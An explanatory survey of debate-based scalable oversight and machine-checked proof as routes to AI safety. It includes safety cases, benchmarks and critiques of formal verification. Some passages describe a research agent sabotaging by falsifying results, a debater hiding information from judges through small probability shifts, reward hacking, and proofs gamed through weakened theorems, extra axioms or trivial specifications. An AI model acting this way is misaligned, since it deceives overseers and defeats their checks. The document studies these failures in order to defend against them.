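With unlimited computing power, the debaters could do more of the judge's work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined *debate query complexity* as the fewest bits a judge can read and still decide a debate correctly. In the earlier example, the judge checks a million-step computation by reading 23 bits, so the debate query complexity of that problem is at most 23. The researchers also proved that the judge can't decide correctly by reading far fewer bits.

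Suppose the right answer may depend on any of a million input bits. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits one at a time, choosing each based on the previous ones, can read fewer than $2^{\ell}$ different positions across all possible inputs. With 19 bits, that is about half a million positions, so some input bits could never affect the verdict. The judge therefore needs to read at least 20. Letting the judge choose bits at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

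More generally, a debate judge who reads only a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input, can decide every problem that debate can decide efficiently, and no others. Strictly, this class of problems is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed extra information for each input length.

Most of these bits only identify where the judge should look, and the rest concern a logical step with a definite answer, so they are not the same as human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the total changes when the debaters have limited computing power or the judge must also consult people's values. The other protocols partly answer this question. They require a constant number of judgements if Alice can write everything out, and a number of order $\rho^d$ if she can't but has stable arguments.

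### Why human judgement is a black box

The three protocols can query the human-judgement oracle but can't use any facts about how it reaches its answers, so they have to work for every possible oracle. Complexity theorists say that a result that holds for every oracle *relativises*. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall's 2025 argument that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The reason is that nobody can write down the program that people follow when they decide whether a contract is fair or a study is flawed.

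Classical interactive proofs, which have a single prover, do not relativise because they turn logic into algebra. They replace "$x$ and $y$" with $xy$, and "not $x$" with $1-x$. When $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1, the algebraic versions give the same results as the logical ones, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as 17. The judge can use these extra values to test a prover's claim about a long formula. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree for at most ten values of $x$. If the judge picks $x$ at random from a million values, a prover who supplied the wrong polynomial has at most a ten-in-a-million chance of escaping detection.

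The trick works only if there is a formula to translate. If one step of the computation is "would a person call this study flawed?", people can answer only for actual studies, and there is no formula to evaluate at $x=17$. Debate avoids this problem because Bob directs the judge to an ordinary question that a person can answer.

Without Bob, the judge cannot check the answers to some problems efficiently. Suppose the right answer depends on whether an odd number of a million human judgements are "yes". Changing any one judgement changes the result, so a judge who has only Alice's word would have to check them all. More generally, no single-prover protocol works for every computation with an oracle, a result Chen and colleagues attribute to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan.

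Chen and colleagues then studied problems with more structure, mainly computations whose result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers changed. Alice first publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the questions and answers she used, so she can't alter them later. She then proves, using standard cryptographic methods, that those answers lead to her conclusion. The judge picks a few of the answers at random and asks people whether they are right. If a false conclusion requires at least 1% of the answers to be wrong, 300 checks would expose it about 95% of the time, even if Alice had used a billion answers.

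Algebra also works when the oracle is itself a polynomial of low degree, and a single question to the oracle is then enough. This assumption suits databases better than human judgement, because there is a standard way to extend any database into such a polynomial.

Neither method needs a second AI system, so neither has to assume that two debaters are equally capable or that one is honest. But Alice must have an explicit description of the whole computation from the start, whereas in Li and colleagues' protocol she can break the claim down as the debate proceeds. Li and colleagues think further progress for debate will also require relaxing the black-box assumption. They consider it implausible that anyone could do this by "reading the code" of human judgement, and leave open whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would help.

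### Judges who make the same mistake

Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgement more robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority. This works well for independent errors. If each person is right 80% of the time, a majority of 11 people is right about 99% of the time. But taking the majority makes the result worse on a question that is likely to mislead each person. If that chance is 80%, the majority is wrong about 99% of the time.

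The theorems do not solve this problem. The 2023 protocol allows for disagreement among people, but it defines correctness by the distribution of their answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed how to handle an oracle that is wrong about some questions as an open problem.

Even random errors by the human judges can obscure the training signal. In the example with $\rho^d=64$, Bob's sampling catches a false answer in about 1.6% of debates. Suppose people misjudge 5% of the final claims at random. An honest Alice then loses 5% of debates and a dishonest one about 6.4%, so telling them apart takes thousands of debates, when 190 would be enough without the errors. If the errors are concentrated in one kind of claim, a dishonest Bob can ignore the sampling rule and steer every debate towards it. An honest Alice could then lose nearly every time. The proof that she can beat any Bob doesn't rule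 this out, because it assumes a correct oracle.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) separates this problem from the design of the protocol. It calls the human oracle $H$ and the procedure that uses its answers $M$. A protocol theorem can show that a debate reaches the same result as $M(H)$, but developers also need to know that "$M(H)$ is safe". That depends on choices outside the theorem, such as when to consult people, how to train them, and whether to show them counterarguments. Random noise can be handled by consulting enough people, but $M$ also has to withstand systematic errors.

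Wei Dai, in a comment on the post, asked how anyone would choose $\varepsilon$, the fraction of errors to allow for. That fraction would be easy to measure on arithmetic problems, but questions where human judgement is the only standard have no answer key to measure it against.

Shared errors are a practical concern. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that judges who explained their verdicts sided with a debater using a biased argument in 121 of 196 cases. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI alignment research contains many tasks without clear success criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

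Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that debate has a good way to combine correlated evidence. In the example of the 99 papers, 40 of the 66 supporting papers might analyse the same survey. Those 40 would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to 40, but a majority vote counts each one separately. Stability does not help, because it concerns errors in the sub-claims, and the fault here is in the rule that combines them. The protocol of Li and colleagues relies on people to confirm that this rule is sound.

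### Harm that honest debate allows

A debate can reach the right verdict for the right reasons and still serve some other purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater, Alice, can prove that it is unsafe while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Nobody asked about the cause, and the debate does not test that suggestion.

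Holland and colleagues analysed this using the version of doubly-efficient debate that allows for people disagreeing. Alice states a probability at each step, and Bob can successfully challenge her only if it is noticeably wrong. She can therefore shift every probability slightly up if some hidden fact is true and slightly down if it is false. They proved that shifts below a certain size barely affect her chance of winning. But the information the shifts reveal about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$, where $\Delta$ is the size of each shift and $T$ the number of steps, until it levels off.

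The effect is slow. For $K=1$, the shifts must be smaller than 1/2,400, so by this formula it would take millions of steps to reveal most of the hidden fact. The theorem also measures the information in the transcript, whether or not a human reader would notice it. Alice would have much more freedom in ordinary language than in this model, because she could choose her words, examples and order of presentation, but no theorem yet describes how much more.

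Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a persistent bias across many steps as well as a single bad estimate. Averaging over 100 steps makes it possible to detect a bias about a tenth as large as the smallest one detectable in a single step. They prove that an unbiased Alice with the right answer still wins at least 60% of debates, while one whose bias is large enough to detect wins at most 1 in 150. The judge has to do more work, and a bias below the new threshold still goes undetected.

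### From a theorem to a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debate. The sketch rests on four claims:

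1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the debate game implies that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become significantly less honest during deployment.
4. The setting in which the company uses the agent can tolerate some errors.

A protocol theorem directly supports only the second claim, and only if the judge's answers are reliable and if honest debaters have the kind of arguments the protocol accepts. Even then, the theorem is about the answers that win debates and does not rule out hidden aims like those Holland and colleagues describe.

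Developers can also use the theory of prover-estimator debate to test the first claim. An honest Alice with stable arguments can reach a known average payoff, so a lower payoff would show that training had failed or that she lacked such arguments. But the test requires a strong Bob, since Alice could also score well against a weak one. Whether training produces two strong debaters is an empirical question.

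The third claim depends on what happens after training, which none of the theorems covers. Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train the agent while the company uses it. The fourth claim is necessary because an average-case guarantee allows a small fraction of wrong answers. A company might tolerate these if sabotage would require many false results over several months, because it would have time to notice. It could not tolerate them if a single false result, such as a report that a dangerous model was safe to release, would be enough for sabotage.

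## The case for machine-checked proof

A debate ends with a question that a judge must answer, so its verdict is only as reliable as that answer. With a machine-checked proof, people only have to judge the specification, which is often much shorter than the work it covers. They can read it without knowing who or what did the work.

### The parts of a verified program

A verified program consists of a specification, code, and a proof that the code meets the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) use *vericoding* to mean that a model receives the specification and writes the code and the proof.

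The sorting function shows how much depends on the specification. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first clause, which requires ascending order, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers to be out of order. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof that the program satisfies this clause.

The second clause, that the output is a rearrangement of the input, rules this program out. That clause isn't enough by itself either, because a program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. Together the clauses determine the output, because a list of numbers has exactly one ascending arrangement. Any two programs that meet the specification therefore give the same answer on every input, even if they use different algorithms.

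Now take a program that does sort. It sets the first number aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and puts the first number back just before the first one that is at least as large (or at the end, if there is none). The proof uses *induction*, which extends a result from shorter lists to longer ones:

1. The program returns an empty list unchanged, which satisfies both clauses.
2. Suppose the program works on every list of $n$ numbers, and someone gives it $n+1$. It sets the first number, $x$, aside and sorts the other $n$ correctly. When it puts $x$ back, everything before $x$ is smaller and everything after is at least as large, so the list is in ascending order. The program has not added or lost any numbers, so the result is a rearrangement of the input.
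3. The program therefore works on lists of one number, then two, and so on for every length.

This short argument covers infinitely many lists, which no set of tests can do. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, calculate what random tests would miss. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, it passes 1,000 random tests with probability

$$(1-10^{-4})^{1000}\approx 0.905.$$

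If a program fails on one input in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. For nearly a decade, the binary search in Java's standard library calculated the middle of a range as `(lo + hi) / 2`. On very large lists, the sum exceeded the largest number the format could hold, but no test used a list that large.

A proof would catch this bug only if it dealt with the arithmetic that computers perform, because in ordinary mathematics `lo + hi` is never too large. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) uses Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean and keeps the limits on integer size. Any addition that might overflow becomes an operation that can fail, and the proof has to show that it never fails.

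### What the kernel checks

In Lean, the proof about sorting would spell out every step, including ones a human reader would find too obvious to mention. The kernel checks that each step follows by one of its fixed rules and that the chain ends in the exact statement to be proved. The check is the same whether the steps came from a mathematician, a search program or a language model's guess. Lean's own search tools are large and complicated, but a bug in one cannot by itself produce a false theorem, because the kernel checks their output like any other proof. A longer proof takes more computing time to check, but the user doesn't have to trust anything more.

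The verification tools Dafny and Verus pass most of the logic to an automatic solver, and the programmer or model only supplies hints. This makes proofs easier to write, but users also have to trust the solver. Lean's developers call Dafny's trusted base "vast", meaning that users must assume a great deal is correct before they can rely on its proofs.

A person who receives a Lean proof from an AI system should also check that it proves the intended theorem, contains no unfinished steps (marked `sorry` in Lean) and uses only accepted axioms. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones. The security company Trail of Bits shows why this list matters in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. It "proved" the theorem in a few lines by exploiting a mismatch between Lean's definition of a text operation and its compiled version.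 The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms included an extra one that amounted to trusting the compiler.

These checks take little effort, but people do not always run them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, explains which tests AI-written Lean code needs and notes that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's papers.

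### What proofs used to cost

Until recently, few people could afford such proofs. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs can do). Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that, as of 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code and its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day of expert work for each line of code. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. For most software, bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and users bore much of the cost of bugs.

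Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Language models were becoming good at writing proofs, which would make verification less expensive. Their fabrications do little harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. AI also increases the need for verification, because people cannot review all the code it writes. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove that the code is correct. Programmers might then stop reading AI-written code, just as they do not read compiler-generated machine code.

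Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification, since someone must still know whether the proved properties are the ones that matter. But writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, so Kleppmann counts this as progress.

### What AI can now prove

Later results support the prediction about cost. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues found that language models could write code and a valid proof for 82% of specifications in Dafny and 44% in Verus, but only 27% in Lean. The table below shows how scores have changed on other sets of tasks, most of which require only a proof about existing code.

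| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 small functions in Lean | 4.9% (2025) | 100% resolved (October 2026) |
| CLEVER | 161 small functions in Lean | 54.0% (2026) | 79.0% resolved, of the 143 tasks tried (October 2026) |
| NTP4VC | 600 proof obligations from industrial software | 3.0% (2026) | 99.5% resolved (October 2026) |
| DafnyBench | 782 Dafny programs with their proof hints removed | about 68% (2024) | about 89% (2025) |
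| VeriContest | 1,007 competition problems in Rust | 13.95% on the main 946 (May 2026) | 100% (October 2026) |

The DafnyBench figures come from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Bursuc and colleagues report 96%, but that counts every program that at least one model could verify. The October 2026 scores for VERINA, CLEVER and NTP4VC come from Ganguly and colleagues. "Resolved" means that the kernel accepted a proof of the statement or its negation. Nine of the NTP4VC obligations were false. Some statements are false because the benchmarks contain errors. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of VERINA and CLEVER, judged only 183 of VERINA's 189 entries correct.

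These scores measure what a system of many agents can do, not what a model can do in a single attempt. In EasyProver, Ganguly and colleagues' system, an AI agent splits a proof into smaller statements and gives them to other agents, which can do the same. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. The researchers used Anthropic's model Fable 5 without further training but did not test it on its own, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the model.

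The VeriContest result is the best guide to current costs. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems that the problems required. The whole run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes per proof.

One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program repeatedly takes the last digit off one number and adds it to the end of another:

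$$(1234,\,0)\to(123,\,4)\to(12,\,43)\to(1,\,432)\to(0,\,4321)$$

A proof about a loop like this needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true after each pass through the loop. Claude's invariant was, roughly, that finishing the reversal from the current pair gives the right answer for the original number. This is true at the start, and each step keeps it true. When the first number reaches 0, nothing is left to reverse, so the second number is the answer. Claude wrote the proof in about two minutes, adding about 150 lines of Lean.

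Serbanuta and colleagues work for the company that makes the verifier, and their test differed from the one in May. In May, GPT-5.5 had one attempt at a proof in Verus, whereas Claude could submit up to 40 attempts in Lean and revise after each. But when the researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's own Verus rules on the 50 problems with the longest proofs, it failed only one, which suggests that better models account for much of the gain. The researchers also had to rewrite every specification for their tool. They confirmed 658 of the new versions with test suites and relied mainly on reviews by an AI agent for the other 349, though some of those reviews covered only a sample.

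Competition programs are short and self-contained, so $1.20 per proof is a poor guide to the cost of verifying a system like seL4. Ganguly and colleagues also built a harder set of tasks, for which an AI agent wrote specifications for translated Rust programs. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of those specifying a function's full contract.

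Evidence also comes from widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the work was a collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source correctly. However, a library with all the proved security properties can still give wrong results.

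Lean's developers also report that Amazon uses a verified program to add random noise to data for privacy, and that Microsoft is verifying parts of its main cryptographic library as engineers rewrite it in Rust. They also describe a general-purpose AI that converted a compression library to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In another project, a researcher working with Claude verified a safety checker for the programming language Move in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, but the researcher still had to supply new proof strategies.

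### Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest demonstration so far is in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ for any $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took about a year to repair. The published proof is 129 pages long and builds on a large body of earlier work.

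Translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean looked like it would take many years. Buzzard has a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise a modern version of the proof, and had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents formalised a complete proof in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded once they had a shared map showing which theorems depended on which.

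Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents usually checked that an intermediate statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. The finished proof includes 106 files adapted from earlier human projects, and about 7% of its lines, excluding automatically generated text, are left over from failed attempts. None of this affects whether the theorem is proved, because the kernel checks every step in the same way.

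Two external checkers confirmed the result, and one also established that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard then compiled the proof and ran that checker himself. On the Xena blog, in *FLT* (2026), he says that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the proof, since he was already 99.9% sure it was true. He is more excited by the prospect of machines checking the research literature, including papers that assume results "known to the experts" without a published proof.

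Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI has made formal verification mainstream, as Kleppmann predicted. Keles mainly cites the number of new companies and the interest of prominent developers, neither of which shows what share of new software comes with a proof.

### Proof as a training signal

Supporters of machine-checked proof also want to use it in training. Developers often reward coding models for passing tests, which Ganguly and colleagues point out can encourage reward hacking. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), David Dalrymple argues that feedback from a trusted kernel is much harder to "reward hack", because the model has to prove its program correct in every case.

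A model could still cheat by weakening the theorem, leaving a step unproved or adding a convenient axiom. EasyProver blocks this by freezing the file up to the end of the theorem's statement and using a separate program to compile the finished proof and check for gaps and extra axioms. In the harder set of tasks, a different agent writes each statement before the prover sees it, so the prover can't choose an easier one. Disproving a statement is also useful, since it shows the developers that the program and the specification do not match. If the prover finds neither a proof nor a refutation, it receives no reward or penalty.

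These measures protect the proof but not the specification. If developers used the one-clause specification for sorting, a model could earn full reward by always returning an empty list, and the kernel would accept its proof. Bursuc and colleagues found a few specifications in their own benchmark that allowed trivial solutions. Some came from errors in automatic translation, and others from people leaving out part of what they wanted. Ganguly and colleagues proposed proof as a reward but did not train a model with it, so their results do not show how well it would work.

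### Guaranteed safe AI

So far, the proofs have been about programs and mathematics. A more ambitious proposal is to prove things about what an AI system does in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describe an approach with three parts:

- a world model of the system's surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
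- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The world is uncertain, so the guarantee will usually be a limit on the probability of harm. It can take the form

$$P_M(\text{harm}\mid\pi)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $M$ is the world model, $\pi$ is the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable probability. The specification defines what counts as harm. Some harms would happen whatever the system did. For this reason, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing.

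A simple example shows how a proof can establish such a limit without simulating millions of cases. Suppose an AI system drains a tank that is 30 cm deep and holds 10 cm of water. In the world model, the level falls by 1 cm each minute with probability 2/3 and rises by 1 cm with probability 1/3, until the tank is empty or overflows. The harm is an overflow. Give each water level $\ell$ the score

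$$V(\ell)=2^{\ell-30}.$$

The score is 1 when the water reaches the top. A fall of 1 cm halves the score and a rise doubles it, so after one minute its average value is

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12V(\ell)+\tfrac13\cdot 2V(\ell)=V(\ell).$$

The score therefore stays the same on average. If the tank overflows with probability $p$, those cases alone contribute $p\times1$ to the average final score, so $p$ cannot exceed the starting score of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million.

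A function like $V$ is called a *certificate*. Finding one may be hard, but anyone can check it by confirming a few conditions. Ammann hopes AI systems will learn certificates for systems too complicated for people to analyse, such as a neural network that controls a power grid. The verifier would not need to trust the AI that found them.

The guarantee applies only to the world model. If a pump fault made rises and falls equally likely, the tank would overflow one time in three. The proof would still be valid, but it would no longer describe the tank. A cautious modeller could assume only that the level rises at most 40% of the time. The certificate $1.5^{\ell-30}$ works in all these cases, but it limits the chance of overflow to about 1 in 3,300 instead of one in a million. Even this model does not cover the faulty pump. People who rely on such a guarantee therefore have to add the chance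 that the model leaves out something important. Whether anyone can build good enough models of the physical world is disputed.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the stronger claim that proof is the only path to *guaranteed* control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work.

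They argue that a much more intelligent system might find flaws that no tester had thought of, or persuade the people who supervise it. Testing and training can make such failures less likely, but cannot show that none remain. However intelligent it is, though, the system cannot do what mathematics or physics makes impossible. If people can prove that a system will meet certain requirements, and the assumptions of the proof hold, greater intelligence does not help the system violate those requirements.

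Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to find these proofs and simple programs to check them, so that nobody has to trust the AI. In their proposal, researchers would use *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, to extract what a large neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They would then verify the code and use it in place of the network, so they would not have to prove things directly about a network that nobody understands.

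The last part of the plan concerns hardware. Software proofs are of little use if an AI system can run on machines that don't require them, so Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that provably follows its own set of rules. For example, a chip might run a program only if the program came with a proof that it met the chip's requirements.

The argument assumes that AI systems will be able to write very large proofs, which the results of 2026 strongly support. Those results do not give the same support to the claim about interpretability, because EasyProver and VeriContest use programs already written as readable code, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro would first have to extract such code from a neural network. The argument also assumes that people can write down the requirements that matter and that hardware will behave as the proof assumes. Finally, even if only proof could *guarantee* safety,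 other methods might still make an AI system safe enough to use.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK agency ARIA has funded the most prominent attempt to put these ideas into practice, its Safeguarded AI programme. It published the original plan in early 2024, when Dalrymple directed the programme. The plan centred on a *gatekeeper*, a system that would stand between a powerful AI and the world and let it act only within proved limits. According to Ammann, who now directs the programme, the plan aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and then to use that success to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

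ARIA originally planned for the programme to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work, but cancelled that part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help, and that ARIA would probably not have chosen any of the applicants.

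ARIA instead decided to expand the programme's tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. Dalrymple wanted to release them openly so that AI companies could use them to train better models, which would make the tools more useful. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires. He said he wanted to start with computing because AI might change society sooner than he had thought, and because results come faster in software than in physical systems. He also wanted tools to help people oversee AI systems carrying out long research projects.

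In a thesis of May 2026, Ammann confirmed the new direction, moving £18 million from training specialised models to building tools and making cybersecurity the first area of application. Ammann also explained that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems whose developers use it, whereas verified software can protect a power grid from an attack by any AI system.

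Cybersecurity is also where formal verification has its best record. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, attackers spent long periods trying to break into systems with formally verified components. The components, which included seL4, withstood the attacks, even on a helicopter that carried people. Ammann notes that the effort of writing proofs has scaled poorly with system size, and expects AI to change this.

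Experts outside the programme also see a role for proof, though not the leading one. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research for *AI Security Priorities*, which ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, behind measures such as sharing incident information and limiting what AI agents may do. These properties are narrower than general safety. One example is that an AI system cannot copy data out of a secure environment.

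The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann still wants to extend its methods to physical applications in energy, transport and medical devices. One design combines a main controller, a monitor that watches for danger, and a simpler backup that can take over, with a proof that covers all three together. The programme is designed so that nobody has to blindly trust the AI systems that do the work, but Ammann acknowledges that how much they can contribute still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

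## The argument that formalisation leaves out what matters

A formal guarantee depends on a written specification and, if it concerns anything outside the computer, on a world model. Since the 1970s, critics have argued that these leave out what people most need to know. Their five main arguments support different conclusions. Few critics want to abandon proof. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, for example, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification but thinks many papers about it claim too much.

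### Programs, models and the world

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The people who met to assess the report doubted it, because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The station's radar had picked up signals reflected from the rising Moon.

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, uses this incident to explain why a program that has been proved correct can still fail. Designers start with a model of the situation, which keeps some features and ignores the rest. They write both the specification and the program in terms of that model, and the proof shows only that the program meets the specification. The model at Thule included missiles but not the Moon, so the program could have raised the same alarm even if the designers had proved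 it correct.

An ordinary mistake in a specification is easier to find than an omission from the model behind it. Smith's example is a program that must take a number $C$ and return $A$ and $B$ such that $A\times B=C$. Given 14, a program that provably meets this specification might return 1 and 14. If the programmer adds that neither answer may be 1, the program might return −1 and −14. A careful reader who knows what factoring is for could spot both problems. But no amount of reading the specification would have revealed that it left out the Moon. Simulations have the same weakness, because their designers build them on the same model.

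Smith's argument shows that a correctness proof is no evidence that the model fits the world, but it leaves open how good the fit is. Smith accepts that warehouse stock and flight paths, unlike negotiations, are regular enough to model fairly well, and that trying to prove a program correct often uncovers bugs. His complaint is partly about the word "correctness", which he wants to replace with "relative consistency". How much the lack of evidence about fit matters depends on how often systems fail because of bad models and requirements. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom the blogger egdaylight quotes, thinks that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements."

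One reply is that a system can check for signs that its model has failed. Smith himself notes that a robot reaching for a wheel can use cameras and force sensors to check that the wheel is where its model places it. The Safeguarded AI design with a main controller, a monitor and a simpler backup relies on the same idea. Such checks work if the failure affects something the system measures and there is time to recover. When people at Thule recognised the problem, they tried to override the system but couldn't, because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

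In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) went further, concluding that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical cause, and people can only learn from experience how physical things behave. A sorting program with a perfect proof can still give the wrong answer if a stray particle flips a bit in the computer's memory.

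The dispute was also about whether anybody had claimed that verification provides an absolute guarantee. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, accused Fetzer of wrongly assuming that this was its purpose. But Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had written in 1969 that people could in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it. The logician Jon Barwise quoted Hoare's sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and a reader pointed out that he had left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that Fetzer was right if "environment" meant the physical surroundings of a real computer. If it meant a mathematical description of those surroundings, the deduction is possible, but it is only as useful as the description is accurate.

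Fetzer's argument is valid, but it applies equally to every use of mathematics. Nobody can prove that a bridge will stand or that a satellite will be in a particular place tomorrow, yet engineers rely on calculations about both. Barwise adds that computers are easier to model than most physical things because people designed them. He thinks, much as Smith does, that users and their surroundings are much harder to model, and that many "bugs" are situations the designers never anticipated.

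Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer refutes only people who think proof makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, the verified microkernel, still test its speed, how it works with other software, whether its functions do what users expect, and the code that the proof assumes is correct. But testing cannot replace proof either, because software that works well in tests may still fail under a condition nobody tried. A driver who has tried a car on ordinary roads can predict roughly how it will handle a steep hill, but Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully and yet might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

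### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that people believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, retell it in their own words, use the result and find that it fits with what they already know. The written proof only begins this process. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group's proof supported the Americans.

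De Millo and colleagues argue that program proofs can't go through this process. The proof for a 300-line program might be 20,000 lines long and contain no idea worth telling a colleague. Nobody will read it, so people must either accept it on faith or not believe it. They also dismiss the hope that machines could do the checking, and predict that a programmer who submitted a real system to an automatic verifier would only ever get the message "NOT VERIFIED".

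That prediction was wrong, as seL4 and the AI-written proofs of 2026 show. A proof assistant's kernel can do much of what De Millo and colleagues thought only readers could do. It would have rejected Kempe's proof, because at least one step did not follow. If the two groups of topologists had written formal proofs, a kernel would have rejected at least one, or the groups would have discovered that they were using different definitions.

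The argument still applies to the few things that a kernel does not check, because people have to believe those. Mathematicians could accept the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 without reading it, because experts had already vetted the formal statement and an independently written checker had accepted the proof. Vetting statements and checkers is a social process of the kind De Millo and colleagues describe, but it covers a short statement and some small programs instead of the whole proof. A specification that a company wrote last week for its own software has not been vetted in this way.

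A formal specification may also be long. De Millo and colleagues mention that the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates to calculate its payroll, and that the specifications of real systems can change daily. Barwise replies that programmers can make verification easier by planning for it and dividing programs into well-defined parts. They can also prove one important property instead of proving that the program meets every requirement. The statement that a program never reads another user's files might fit on a page even if the program's full requirements fill volumes.

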